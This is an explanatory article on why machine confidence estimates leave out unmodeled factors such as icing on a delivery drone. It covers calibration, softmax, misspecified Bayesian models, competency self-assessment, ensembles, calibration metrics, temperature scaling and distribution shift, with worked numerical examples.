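# Confidence estimates that leave out unmodeled factors, and how people misread them

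## What a confidence estimate takes into account and what it leaves out

A confidence estimate is a number or range that a system gives for how likely its answer, prediction or plan is to be right or to succeed. Rain forecasts and medical risk scores include one, and a language model will usually give one if asked. The operator, the person who reads the estimate and must decide whether to rely on the system, wants to know the chance of success all things considered. The system can't give that, because it computes its estimate from the quantities it has variables for. Anything else that matters affects the estimate only through the past data, if at all.

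Suppose a delivery drone's software reads the battery charge, the distance and the weight of the payload before take-off, and reports a 95% chance of completing the flight. The software has no variable for icing, which is a realistic but serious omission. Ice on a propeller cuts its thrust and raises the power it needs, according to *A Survey of Medical Drones from Flight Dynamics, Guidance, Navigation, and Control* (2026), and the lost thrust can quickly lead to loss of control.

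Battery charge, distance and payload are the drone's represented variables, meaning that they enter its model or input and can therefore change its estimate. Ice is an unmodeled factor. It affects the outcome but is not a represented variable, so the estimate before take-off is the same on an icy runway as on a dry one. A related term in machine learning is "unobservables", which *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) defines as features that influence the outcome but are unavailable to the model. Some of them may be available to a human. At a child-welfare hotline, for instance, a risk model uses administrative records about the family, but only the call worker hears the call.

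Even careful designers leave factors out of a confidence estimate. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that machines and their designers have limited information and computing power, so designers consider some of the factors that affect a task but not others. Its running example is an autonomous truck that delivers doughnuts while avoiding a motorcycle gang. The designers considered how the truck moves along the roads and how the gang typically behaves, but they may well not have considered how unusual weather affects the ground sensors that locate the gang.

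The truck's estimate of whether it can make the delivery and the drone's 95% are both self-assessments, which are confidence estimates about a system's own performance on a task. Language models produce self-assessments as well as estimates of their confidence in particular claims. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. A model's assessment of its own competence bears on whether it should answer directly, use a tool or ask for help.

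### How an omitted factor gets into the figure

Write x for the represented variables and z for the omitted factor, which here takes two values, ice and no ice. The drone's estimate is then

q(x) = Σ_z P(success | x, z) · P(z | x)

The confidence estimate is an average of the chance of success with ice and the chance without it, each weighted by how often that condition occurred in past flights like this one. Nobody has to program this average, because software that looks up what share of earlier flights with this charge, distance and payload arrived will get the same number. Those earlier flights include the icy ones, whether or not anyone recorded the ice.

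Suppose, with invented numbers, that flights like this one succeed 95% of the time without ice and 20% of the time with it. If the past data held no icy flights, the ice term has zero weight and the drone reports 95%. If 2% of past flights were icy, it reports

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.935

or 93.5%. Now let winter come, or let the company open a route over the hills, so that 20% of flights meet ice. The true success rate becomes

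0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80

The weights in q(x) still come from the old data, so the drone keeps reporting the same estimates as before. If the operator sees ice on the wings before a flight, the weights no longer apply, and the chance for that flight is 20%.

| Icy flights in the past data | Situation now | Drone reports | Actual chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No flights are icy | 95% | 95% |
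| 2% | 2% of flights are icy | 93.5% | 93.5% on average |
| None | 20% of flights are icy | 95% | 80% on average |
| 2% | 20% of flights are icy | 93.5% | 80% on average |
| 2% | Operator sees ice on this aircraft | 93.5% | 20% for this flight |

Each extra percentage point of icy flights lowers the success rate by three quarters of a point, so a small share of icy flights is easy to miss. Over 200 flights, the difference between 95% and 93.5% is three failures, which could easily be due to chance.

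### Calibrated but coarse

If 2% of the flights in the drone's data were icy and 2% of flights still are, its confidence figure is calibrated. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the cases given 80% turn out right. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) writes the condition as P(Y = 1 | s(X) = r) = r, which means that a share r of all the individuals who receive the score r has the outcome.

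Out of a thousand such flights, 980 are free of ice, and 931 of those arrive. The other 20 are icy, and 4 of those arrive. That makes 935 arrivals, which matches the reported 93.5%. But when ice is taken into account, each flight's chance of arriving is either 95% without ice or 20% with it. Icy flights are 2% of the total but account for 16 of the 65 failures, about a quarter.

Calibration ensures that forecasts match how many events occur, but not that they identify which ones. This point is central to Höltgen's (2026) account of what probabilities are for in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*. Calibration is a surprisingly weak property. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) imagines a place where it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who ignores the weather and announces 50% every evening is calibrated there, and so is one with a crystal ball who always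 correctly announces 0% or 100%.

As *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) points out, a calibrated 50% for heads may mean that the coin is fair, or that the predictor can't tell apart two coins with opposite biases. The gap between a calibrated score and the true probability in the individual case is called grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (2022) offers an estimator that puts a lower bound on this loss, though an upper bound is much harder to get.

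The problem is even worse for an unmodeled factor, because that research measures the gap against the true probability given the model's own input, and the drone's input doesn't include ice. An analyst who had only the drone's variables and outcomes could confirm the 93.5% figure every year without discovering that it combines two very different kinds of flight.

A coarse figure can still be useful. Höltgen proves that if predictions are calibrated within each set of events that matter equally to the decision-maker, then the total expected utility equals the total utility the decision-maker actually receives. A company that loses the same amount on every failed parcel can therefore budget using 93.5% without accounting for ice. The condition fails when the stakes are correlated with the omitted factor. If urgent medicines fly mostly in freezing weather, because that's when the roads close,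 then fewer than 93.5% of urgent deliveries will arrive, even though 93.5% is right for the fleet as a whole.

### When the ice changes, and when the operator can see it

A confidence estimate stays calibrated if an omitted factor varies as it did before, but it becomes wrong on average if that pattern changes. If 20% of flights are now icy and the drone still reports a 93.5% chance of success, a thousand flights will have 135 more failures than the estimate implies.

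Each bit of ice is as dangerous as before, but there is more of it, so flights with the same charge, distance and payload now arrive less often. Nothing in the drone's input accounts for the difference. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained or calibrated on and those it meets in use. Tests on real models show that such a shift can make calibration much worse. If the fleet moved to a desert instead, 93.5% would be a slight underestimate.

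A calibrated estimate can be wrong for a particular case even when nothing in the world has changed. Dawid gives the example of a student called Karl. If an assessor knows nothing that distinguishes Karl from other students, the group's failure rate is a reasonable estimate of his chance of failing. Once the assessor learns that Karl is particularly bright, that rate is no longer a reasonable estimate for him, though it is still just as accurate for the group.

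Ice on the wings also makes the drone's estimate wrong for a particular flight. Over the season, 93.5% of flights may still arrive, but a drone with ice on its wings has only a 20% chance. If the wings are dry on a warm afternoon, the operator should raise the estimate to 95%.

The drone's operator has private information, meaning relevant knowledge that the system lacks. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a probability calibrated over the model's inputs may not be calibrated once a human adds such information, and that it can then lead to a worse decision than the human's own information would have supported. The example makes the operator's task unrealistically easy by supplying the 20%, whereas a real operator would know that ice is bad but have to guess how bad.

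Dawid's general rule is that a risk is always relative to the information used to assess it. Forecasts based on more detailed information vary around the coarser forecast and average out to it. For example, if 2% of flights are icy, forecasts of 20% for those flights and 95% for the rest average out to 93.5%. If only the coarser information is available, he sees no value in speculating about the finer probabilities, but someone who has the finer information should use it.

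### Why every figure has conditions

The scope of an estimate is the set of conditions under which it was derived or tested and is meant to hold. For a drone with no icy flights in its data, the scope of the 95% is ice-free flight, whether or not anybody wrote that down. The 95% is a conditional estimate: the probability of the outcome given the represented variables and given that the system's assumptions hold. An unconditional estimate, as the term is used here, is the probability of the outcome after allowing for the chance that those assumptions fail. With A standing for "the assumptions hold", the two are related by

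P(success | x) = P(success | x, A) · P(A | x) + P(success | x, not A) · P(not A | x)

The drone supplies only the first factor on the right, the chance of success without ice. If that is 95%, and the operator puts the chance of ice at 20% and the chance of success in ice also at 20%, the overall chance of success is 80%. Even an operator with no idea how the drone flies in ice can use the same 20% chance of ice to put the overall chance of success between 76% and 96%.

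The complaint that "the 95% was wrong" can therefore mean several things. If only 85% of ice-free flights arrive, someone miscalculated the figure, and better statistics would fix it. If 95% of ice-free flights do arrive but the company relied on the figure through an icy winter, the figure was sound and the company used it outside its scope. If the operator saw the ice and launched because of the figure, the figure was sound but left out something the operator could see. Recomputing the ice-free success rate would not have helped in the last two cases.

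The 80% in the example is "unconditional" only with respect to ice. The engineers should probably fit an ice sensor, and the drone would then report 95% or 20% depending on whether there was ice. Each of those figures would still be an average over gusts, worn motors and birds.

Odds that look like facts of nature also leave out some factors. Höltgen gives the example of a symmetrical twenty-sided die, where the one-in-twenty chance for each face depends on treating the die as fair and ignoring the table, the throw and everything else. Usually that's harmless, because nobody can do better. But in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette outcomes better than the standard odds, and used it successfully in casinos.

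Dawid sees no reason why a confidence estimate must settle on a stable value as the system takes more into account, and little evidence that it does. Each added detail shrinks the group of comparable cases, until only the case in question is left. Hu reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Anyone can group together the cases that an imperfect predictor gets wrong, and the predictor will be miscalibrated within that group, so only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group.

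The reference class problem is the old puzzle of which group's frequency to use for an individual who belongs to many groups. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every theory of probability fit to guide belief and action faces this problem.

Listing all the assumptions doesn't fully solve the problem either. Israelsen and colleagues say the number of assumptions behind a sophisticated agent is "staggeringly large", and that programs to check them all could require more computation than the agent itself. Designers also can't know in advance which assumptions will matter. And an agent can still succeed when an assumption fails. The doughnut truck may get through because the gang's motorcycles break down, and one in five icy flights still arrives.

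Every confidence estimate depends on conditions, and in practice it matters which of them the operator knows about. Israelsen and colleagues give an example of a competence statement that includes its conditions. The truck can avoid the gang over 80 kilometres with 200 kilograms of doughnuts, at no more than 50 kilometres an hour, with the ground sensors working between 0 and 30 °C. A dispatcher who reads this when it is below freezing can tell that the claim doesn't apply that day, but couldn't tell that from a bare "95%". Operators often don't know what an estimate depends on. Holstein and colleagues cite interviews in which workers at a child-maltreatment hotline were unsure which information their risk model had and which it lacked.

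## How a machine derives confidence from its own model

A system with a long record of similar flights can look up how many of them arrived. For a new route or aircraft without such a record, the software has to compute its confidence estimate from a model, which is a set of formulas or a trained network that represents the relevant part of the world. Classifiers, Bayesian estimators and planners all do this, and the method determines which factors the estimate can't account for.

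### Softmax confidence

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. Suppose the drone has to pick a landing spot, and a neural network classifies the ground under its camera as grass, tarmac or water. For each picture the network computes one score per class, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, so that every value is positive, and then divides each value by the total, so that they add up to one:

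P(class i) = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

Now the drone flies over a solar farm, and the network's training pictures contained none. The network computes three scores anyway. With invented but plausible numbers, the dark, flat panels come out as tarmac:

| Class | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1.0 | 2.72 | 4.6% |
| Tarmac | 4.0 | 54.60 | 92.6% |
| Water | 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.8% |

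The 92.6% is an estimate of the probability of tarmac given that the ground is grass, tarmac or water. If 40% of pictures like this one show some other surface, the chance of tarmac is 0.6 × 92.6%, or about 56%. Softmax has no term for the 40% because it divides all the probability among the listed classes.

Converting scores to probabilities also discards a possible warning that the picture matches none of the classes well. Subtracting 10 from every score would make all three matches very poor but leave the probabilities exactly the same, because only the differences between scores matter. Multiplying the scores does change the probabilities. In a simple classifier whose scores are weighted sums of the input features, doubling the features doubles the scores, which raises the 92.6% to 99.7%. An input far from anything in the training data can therefore get a higher probability than a typical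 one.

Engineers often correct overconfident classifiers by dividing all the scores by a constant. Dividing by 2 would lower the tarmac figure to 72%. But they choose the constant by checking the figures against test pictures, and if those show only grass, tarmac and water, the correction is right only for those three. Adding a fourth class, "other", helps more, but the network has to learn it from examples, and one that learned it from rooftops and car parks may still label solar panels as tarmac. No extra class will help with black ice on tarmac if the ice doesn't show in the picture.

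### A Bayesian model with a biased sensor

A Bayesian model starts with a family of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. Bayes' theorem uses incoming data to shift probability towards the hypotheses that made those data more likely, and the result is the posterior distribution. The probabilities always sum to one, as with softmax, so data can only move probability among the hypotheses in the family.

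Suppose the drone measures the air temperature before take-off. Its model treats each reading as the true temperature plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 °C. In fact the thermometer sits next to a warm battery and reads 0.5 °C too high every time. No hypothesis in the family includes this bias.

If the prior is nearly flat, the posterior after n readings is a normal curve centred on their average, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96/√n, which is ±0.98 °C with 4 readings and ±0.20 °C with 100. Averaging removes the noise but leaves the bias, so the intervals close in on a temperature half a degree too high. The chance that an interval contains the true temperature is

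Φ(1.96 − 0.5√n) − Φ(−1.96 − 0.5√n)

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. For 4 readings this is Φ(0.96) − Φ(−2.96), or 83%. For 100 readings it is Φ(−3.04) − Φ(−6.96), or 0.1%.

| Readings | 95% interval | How often it contains the true temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.96 °C | 92% |
| 4 | ±0.98 °C | 83% |
| 16 | ±0.49 °C | 48% |
| 64 | ±0.25 °C | 2% |
| 100 | ±0.20 °C | 0.1% |

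More data here makes the model more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the air is at −0.2 °C and the readings average +0.3 °C. After 4 readings, the model gives a 73% chance that the air is above freezing. After 100 readings with the same average, it gives 99.9%.

Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of values that depends on the model, the prior and the actual distribution of the data. That set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but otherwise it may contain several values, and the posterior need not converge to any one of them.

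Usually, the posterior shrinks to the one value in the model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012, *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*). This divergence measures how poorly one distribution stands in for another. For the thermometer, a hypothesised temperature t has a divergence of (t − T − 0.5)²/2, where T is the true temperature. The divergence is smallest at t = T + 0.5, where it is zero.

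The zero means that the wrong temperature fits the readings perfectly, so testing the readings against the model cannot reveal the bias, however many readings there are. Finding it requires outside information, such as a reading from a second thermometer. Here the best-fitting temperature is half a degree from the true one. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, notes that theorists usually assume the best-fitting value is the one they want to know, though some work allows the two to differ.

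Kleijn and van der Vaart are mainly concerned with a different fault, an interval of the wrong width. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and the model assumes 1, the intervals have the right centre but only half the proper width, and they contain the true value about 67% of the time however many readings there are. *Variational bagging* (2025) repeats the general warning that Bayesian intervals from a misspecified model may not have their stated coverage, even in large samples. This fault is visible in the data, because the readings scatter more than the model predicts. A standard correction called the sandwich covariance uses the actual scatter to restore the proper width. It would not help with the biased thermometer, because that thermometer's readings scatter exactly as the model predicts.

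A more flexible model doesn't necessarily help either. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the theory to models with infinitely many parameters, where the posterior still concentrates around whatever is closest to the truth within the prior's range. For example, a modeler could let the thermometer's noise take any shape and still get the temperature wrong.

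Putting the bias into the model does help. If the modeler adds an unknown constant offset, with a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the 95% interval after 100 readings is ±1.00 °C instead of ±0.20 °C. More readings can never narrow it below ±0.98 °C, because repeated readings from one thermometer can't separate its offset from the temperature. This interval reflects the real uncertainty much better, but the modeler can only include an offset they have thought of.

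### Counting successes in simulation

A planner can estimate its chance of success by simulating its plan. It needs a world model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, usually with some randomness for things like gusts. The software simulates the plan step by step from the present situation and records whether the flight arrives. After many runs, it reports the share that succeeded.

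If 9,500 of 10,000 simulated flights arrive, the estimate is 95%, with a sampling error of about plus or minus 0.4 percentage points. A million runs would cut that to 0.04 points. But this margin covers only chance variation among the simulated flights. If the world model leaves out ice and 20% of real flights meet it, the real success rate is 80%, using the earlier figures for the drone. A million runs would only make the 95% estimate more precise, much as taking more readings from the biased thermometer wouldn't remove its bias.

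Success rates from real flights reflect some of the effect of ice even if nobody recorded it, but a simulation includes that effect only if someone programmed it or the model learned it from data that contained ice.

Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, built a planner of this kind for a simulated small fixed-wing drone. Its world model is a neural network trained on 40,000 one-minute flights in which a detailed flight simulator applied random control actions. The model's state has 18 variables covering position, orientation, speeds and rates of turn, wind in three directions, battery level, air temperature and payload.

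The drone had 60 seconds to visit as many of six targets as possible, in calm air or in a steady wind, and its self-assessments reflected how the wind changed what it could achieve because its model includes wind as a variable. The model also includes air temperature, but not ice. The experimenters held the temperature at 288 K, about 15 °C, and describe no icing in the simulator that produced the training flights. A cold day could change the temperature input without giving the network any information about ice on the wings.

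### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

A success rate from simulation is only as reliable as the plan, the world model and the definition of success behind it. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) is a framework for assessing these parts separately. Israelsen and colleagues divide the machine's self-assessment into five factors.

| Factor | Question | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Are the plan's likely outcomes good enough? | Tested in simulation and with users |
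| Solver quality | Is the planning algorithm good enough for this task? | Tested in simulation and with users |
| Model quality | Does the world model match what actually happens? | Tested on a ground robot |
| Alignment quality | Does the formal task match what the user wants? | Proposed |
| Past experience | How did this and similar tasks go before? | Proposed |

Outcome assessment starts from simulated runs like the drone's. The user first sets a minimum acceptable result, such as a total reward of zero. The software then simulates the task many times and computes two averages over all the runs. U is the average amount by which runs beat the minimum, with failures counted as zero, and L is the average amount by which they fall short, with successes counted as zero. In its simplest form the index is

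outcome assessment = (U − L) / (U + L)

It is +1 if every run beats the minimum, −1 if every run falls short, and 0 if the gains and shortfalls balance.

The index isn't a probability of success. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' examples, a task has an even chance of beating the minimum by 25 or missing it by 5. U is 12.5 and L is 2.5, so the index is 0.67, although the task fails half the time. A variant counts only successes and failures and ignores their size. For a success probability p, it is 2p − 1, so the drone's 95% would become 0.9. The main version carries more information but is ambiguous, because a moderately positive value may mean likely small gains with a remote chance of a large loss, or an unlikely large gain with small losses the rest of the time.

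In 10,000 simulated deliveries on one map, the truck was captured slightly more often than it succeeded, and the index was negative. The truck was following the best plan for that map, so the low score reflected a hard task rather than poor planning. The index was higher on maps with more escape routes.

Solver quality measures how good the planning itself is. Finding the best plan often takes too long, so a planner searches only some of the possibilities or looks only a few steps ahead. FaMSeC compares the rewards of the planner in use with those of a slower, trusted planner, and a score near 1 means that the two do about equally well. A planner can do very well on one map and badly on another. On a network of 13 road junctions, planners that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead all scored between 0.99 and 1.01. On a network of 45 junctions, where the trusted planner looked 25 steps ahead, planners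 that looked 7 and 10 steps ahead scored 0.37 and 0.43.

The trusted planner may be too slow to run for every new task, so Israelsen and colleagues trained neural networks on 341 random road maps to predict how well the planner would do.

However, both planners use the same world model. If bad weather disables the ground sensors and the model has no variable for that, the trusted planner's plan also ignores the weather, and solver quality can still be a perfect 1. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) state in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* that they studied outcome assessment and solver quality as if the other factors were ideal, with user intent perfectly understood and the model a perfect description of the task. In effect, they treated the system's assumptions as certain to hold.

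They also describe a study in which 255 paid participants each decided whether to dispatch the truck on 40 deliveries. Reporting either index or both raised participants' scores strongly and their stated trust more weakly. This is good evidence that such reports can improve decisions. But the deliveries were simulated, so the study didn't test the indices against factors their designers had overlooked.

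### Can a model-quality score detect a missing variable?

Israelsen and colleagues judge a world model by how well it fits the truck's experience. The truck logs where it was, what it did and what happened next, and a statistical test measures how plausible that log would be if the model were correct. The truck can't run the test before its first delivery on a new road network because it has no log yet.

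*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes a score that applies this idea to a ground robot. Before the robot sets off, its software simulates the drive ten times to get an average predicted position and a spread for each moment. Once a second during the drive, it compares the measured position with the prediction and computes a surprise index for each of the three position coordinates. The index is the probability, under the model, of a position further from the average than the measured one. If the model predicts 5 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, a measurement of 5.2 metres gives 0.84 and a measurement of 3 metres gives 0.05. The model-quality score is the lowest of the three indices, and a low score means a poor match.

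In simulation, with 20 drives per condition, the score averaged 0.88 when the world model was accurate. It fell to 0.16 when a patch of floor halved the robot's speed and jolted it, and to 0.08 when a wall blocked the path. The world model contained neither the patch nor the wall, and the robot couldn't sense the patch directly. So the score can reveal that the model is missing something, even something nobody thought of, provided the missing factor pushes the robot off its predicted course.

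Revising the estimate is harder. When the score drops below a threshold, the software simulates the rest of the drive again and reports a new outcome assessment. Conlon and colleagues tested this on a course with both a bad patch and a wall, this time giving the robot sensors for both and letting it add each one to its world model when it encountered it. As a reference, they also recalculated confidence at every step. This reference confidence started high, dropped at about 20 seconds when the robot found the patch, and fell close to zero at about 40 seconds when it found the wall. With a sensitive enough threshold, the triggered assessments closely matched the reference.

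Without a sensor for the patch, the robot would have run its new simulations on a normal floor again. It would have had a good warning that its model was wrong, but no sound new estimate of its chances.

Checking the score took about 3 milliseconds, while each new outcome assessment took about 46 seconds. A more sensitive threshold made the assessments more accurate but took more of the mission's time.

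For the delivery drone, the worst limitation is that the score can't reflect a problem until it affects the flight. Before take-off there is no flight to compare with the prediction, so ice on the wings doesn't change the score. In the air, lost thrust might show up as lost height, but perhaps too late to turn back. If the model already predicts a wide range of outcomes because of gusts, the effect of a moderate loss of thrust may fall within that range.

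The designers also choose which variables to check. In these experiments they chose only position, so a fault that drained the battery twice as fast but left the robot on course wouldn't have lowered the score. The simulator supplied the robot's exact position, and a camera system supplied accurate positions in the physical tests. A constant error in the position measurements, like the thermometer's 0.5 °C error, could be much harder to detect, particularly if the predictions started from the same faulty measurements.

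Israelsen and colleagues classify missing variables as a problem of alignment quality, not model quality. They use the term "coverage" for whether the model includes everything relevant to the task. They know of no current technique that can answer the basic questions about coverage, though they suggest that formal verification and machine learning may eventually help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, required teams in its Competency Aware Machine Learning program to measure coverage. It's much easier to compare predicted success rates with real ones after enough missions, but a mismatch doesn't show which variable is missing.

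Past experience might eventually make up for some of what the model omits. Suppose high fuel prices lead the motorcycle gang to stop chasing trucks and ambush them at places that are hard to escape from. The truck's designers didn't model this, but other trucks' losses could lower its confidence before it sets out. That would take enough captures to reveal the pattern, and Israelsen and colleagues leave the past-experience factor for future work. They accept that their framework has the blind spots of its statistics, and that a machine can at best detect what its designers built it to look for. The surprise index is a partial exception, since its designers must choose where to look for a discrepancy but don't have to guess its cause. Separate monitors, which judge whether a case lies within an estimate's scope, take a similar approach.

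### When every member of an ensemble has the same omission

An ensemble is a group of models that do the same task but differ in their random starting points, training data or design. Engineers often treat disagreement among the members as a sign of uncertainty. Suppose that, for the solar farm, three of five classifiers assign 93% to tarmac, while the other two assign 93% to water and 4% to tarmac. The average for tarmac drops to about 57%, and the disagreement is a useful warning. But the average still divides all the probability among grass, tarmac and water, leaving none for a solar farm.

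If all five models receive only the battery charge, distance and payload, ice on the drone's wings changes neither the average nor the spread of their predictions. Adding a hundred more models with the same inputs wouldn't change this.

Suppose the thermometer's 100 readings are split evenly among five models. Their estimates will typically differ from one another by a few tenths of a degree, because each model has only 20 readings to average out the noise. But all five estimates, and their average, centre on a temperature half a degree too high. The spread among the estimates reflects the noise but not the bias they share.

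An ensemble can reveal an omitted factor only if at least one of its models includes that factor. One of the five drone models might also use readings from an ice sensor. On an icy day, its estimate would be 20% while the other four models' estimates were 95%, and the average would be 80%. That is far too high for an icy flight, so the operator would need to see the separate estimates and find out why one was so low.

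## Why calibration fails when an unmodeled factor changes

A system's owners can compare its confidence estimates with what happened, however the system produced them. If the estimates turn out too high, the owners can often correct them without changing the model. Both the comparison and the correction are based on past cases, so they stay reliable only while new cases resemble the old ones.

### Measuring calibration

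Suppose the delivery drone makes 1,000 flights in autumn, with no ice, and reports 95%, 80% or 60% confidence before each one, depending on the charge, distance and payload. In winter it makes the same mix of flights and reports the same figures, but 20% of the flights encounter ice. The arrival numbers are again invented.

| Drone reports | Flights per season | Arrived in autumn | Arrived in winter |
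|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 475 (95%) | 400 (80%) |
| 80% | 300 | 246 (82%) | 204 (68%) |
| 60% | 200 | 116 (58%) | 96 (48%) |

A reliability diagram plots these results, with the reported confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of flights that arrived on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. The autumn points lie within 2 percentage points of it, and the winter points lie 12 to 15 percentage points below it. Most systems report many confidence levels rather than three, so analysts first sort the predictions into bins, such as 90% to 100%.

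Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, and weights each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

For autumn this gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.0 percentage point. For winter it gives 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 12 = 13.5 points. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, overconfidence in one bin can't cancel underconfidence in another. Errors do cancel within a bin, so a bin that mixes icy and ice-free flights can still show no error.

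Another weakness of ECE is that it can be zero for estimates that don't help in choosing between flights. This would happen if a drone reported 83.7%, the autumn average, before every flight. The Brier score accounts for this. It is the average squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for an arrival and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. For a flight with a reported 95%, the squared difference is 0.0025 if the drone arrives and 0.9025 if it doesn't. Over the autumn, the drone's estimates score 0.117, while a constant 83.7% scores 0.136. In winter, the drone's score rises to 0.214, slightly worse than the 0.210 for reporting the winter average of 70% every time.

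Not all of that rise is a calibration problem. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, use a standard breakdown of the Brier score:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty measures how unpredictable the outcomes are overall. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely successes from likely failures. Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration, so a higher value is worse. For the drone, the Brier score is 0.1364 − 0.0197 + 0.0002 in autumn and 0.2100 − 0.0148 + 0.0185 in winter. Most of the increase comes from uncertainty, because arrivals are harder to predict at a 70% rate than at 84%. An increase in the Brier score is therefore not enough to conclude that calibration has failed.

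### Temperature scaling

The usual fix for an overconfident classifier is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's scores by a constant. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made the method popular.

1. Engineers train the network and leave its weights alone from then on.
2. They take a validation set, which is a set of labelled cases that the network didn't train on.
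3. For each case they divide all the network's scores by a constant T, the temperature, and apply softmax.
4. They add up −log(probability of the correct class) over all the cases. The total is large if the network often gave the correct class a low probability.
5. They repeat this for other values of T, keep the one with the smallest total, and use it for every later case.

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence. It never changes which class has the highest score, so accuracy stays exactly the same.

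Suppose a landing classifier has two classes, tarmac and water, and always scores its preferred class 2.94 higher than the other. Softmax converts that gap to 95% confidence. The classifier is right on 80% of the validation pictures, so the best temperature T is the one that lowers its confidence to 80%. A confidence of 80% requires a gap of 1.39, so T is 2.94 / 1.39, or about 2.12.

Now the drone flies in fog, where the classifier is right only 60% of the time. If the scores still differ by 2.94, the classifier still reports 80%. On another route, in very clear air, the classifier is right 95% of the time. The original 95% would have been correct there, but the repair lowers it to 80%. The repair uses only one number from the validation pictures, 2.12, which suits the mix of weather in those pictures and may not suit any other.

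Guo and colleagues found that most of the networks they tested had a calibration error of 4 to 10 percentage points before any correction. A 110-layer network that sorted pictures into 100 classes had an error of 16.5 points, which temperature scaling cut to 1.3. They explain that networks become overconfident because, once a large network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, further training can reduce the loss only by raising the confidence. Temperature scaling adjusts a single number and takes a fraction of a second to compute, but they state that it assumes the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution.

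Calibration also depends on the labels. Where people disagree about the right answer, a validation set usually records only the majority vote. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) used datasets with about 50 or 100 human judgments per item, and fitted one temperature to the majority votes and another to the full spread of answers. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the temperature fitted to the full spread was 1.26 to 3.48 times as high as the one fitted to the majority votes. A temperature fitted to majority votes therefore leaves a model too confident on questions that divide people.

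### Three ways the data can shift

As before, y is the outcome and x is the set of represented variables. A distribution shift can change the mix of inputs, how often each outcome occurs, or the relation between inputs and outcomes.

| What changes | What stays the same | Drone example | Can inputs alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs, P(x) | P(y given x) | More long flights with heavy parcels | Yes |
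| How common each outcome is, P(y) | P(x given y) | More of the motors are worn | Only if engineers know that nothing else changed |
| The relation, P(y given x) | P(x) | More flights meet ice | No |

A change in the mix of inputs, called covariate shift, can make estimates miscalibrated even if a flight with a given charge, distance and payload is as likely to arrive as before. This can happen if the estimates were calibrated only because their errors balanced. Suppose the drone's estimate of its chance of arriving is 10 points too high for heavy parcels and 10 points too low for light ones, and the company carries equal numbers of each. If the company switches entirely to heavy parcels, every estimate will be 10 points too high. The company could detect the switch from a log of payloads, but not the size of the error.

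Google Research's blog post *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* describes models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, whose accuracy varied greatly at hospitals outside their training data, partly because of subtle differences in how hospitals take and process the images. The example doesn't show whether the models' stated confidence changed with their accuracy. A model that became less accurate at a new hospital would still be calibrated if its confidence fell by the same amount, but nothing in its training would guarantee that.

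Label shift, a change in how common each outcome is, typically happens when a disease spreads or equipment ages. Suppose a vibration alarm goes off for 90% of worn motors and 10% of sound ones. If 10% of motors are worn, the alarm goes off for 18% of all motors, and half of those are worn, so "50% likely to be worn" is a calibrated estimate when the alarm goes off. If 30% of motors are worn, the alarm goes off for 34% of them, and 79% of those are worn, so the 50% estimate is far too low. An engineer who sees the alarm rate climb from 18% to 34% can calculate that 30% of motors are now worn, but only by assuming that the alarm still responds to worn and sound motors as it did before. If loose mountings are shaking sound motors, the alarm rate also rises, and the calculation gives the wrong answer.

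Ice changes how the inputs relate to the outcome. A thousand winter flights can have the same charges, distances and payloads as a thousand autumn flights, so no test on those inputs could tell the seasons apart. The company has to learn about the change from flight outcomes or from an outside source. Flight outcomes come fairly quickly. If the drone reports 93.5% confidence and 80% of flights arrive, the company would expect about 3 failures in 50 flights and would get about 10. For a medical forecast of five-year survival, the same check takes five years.

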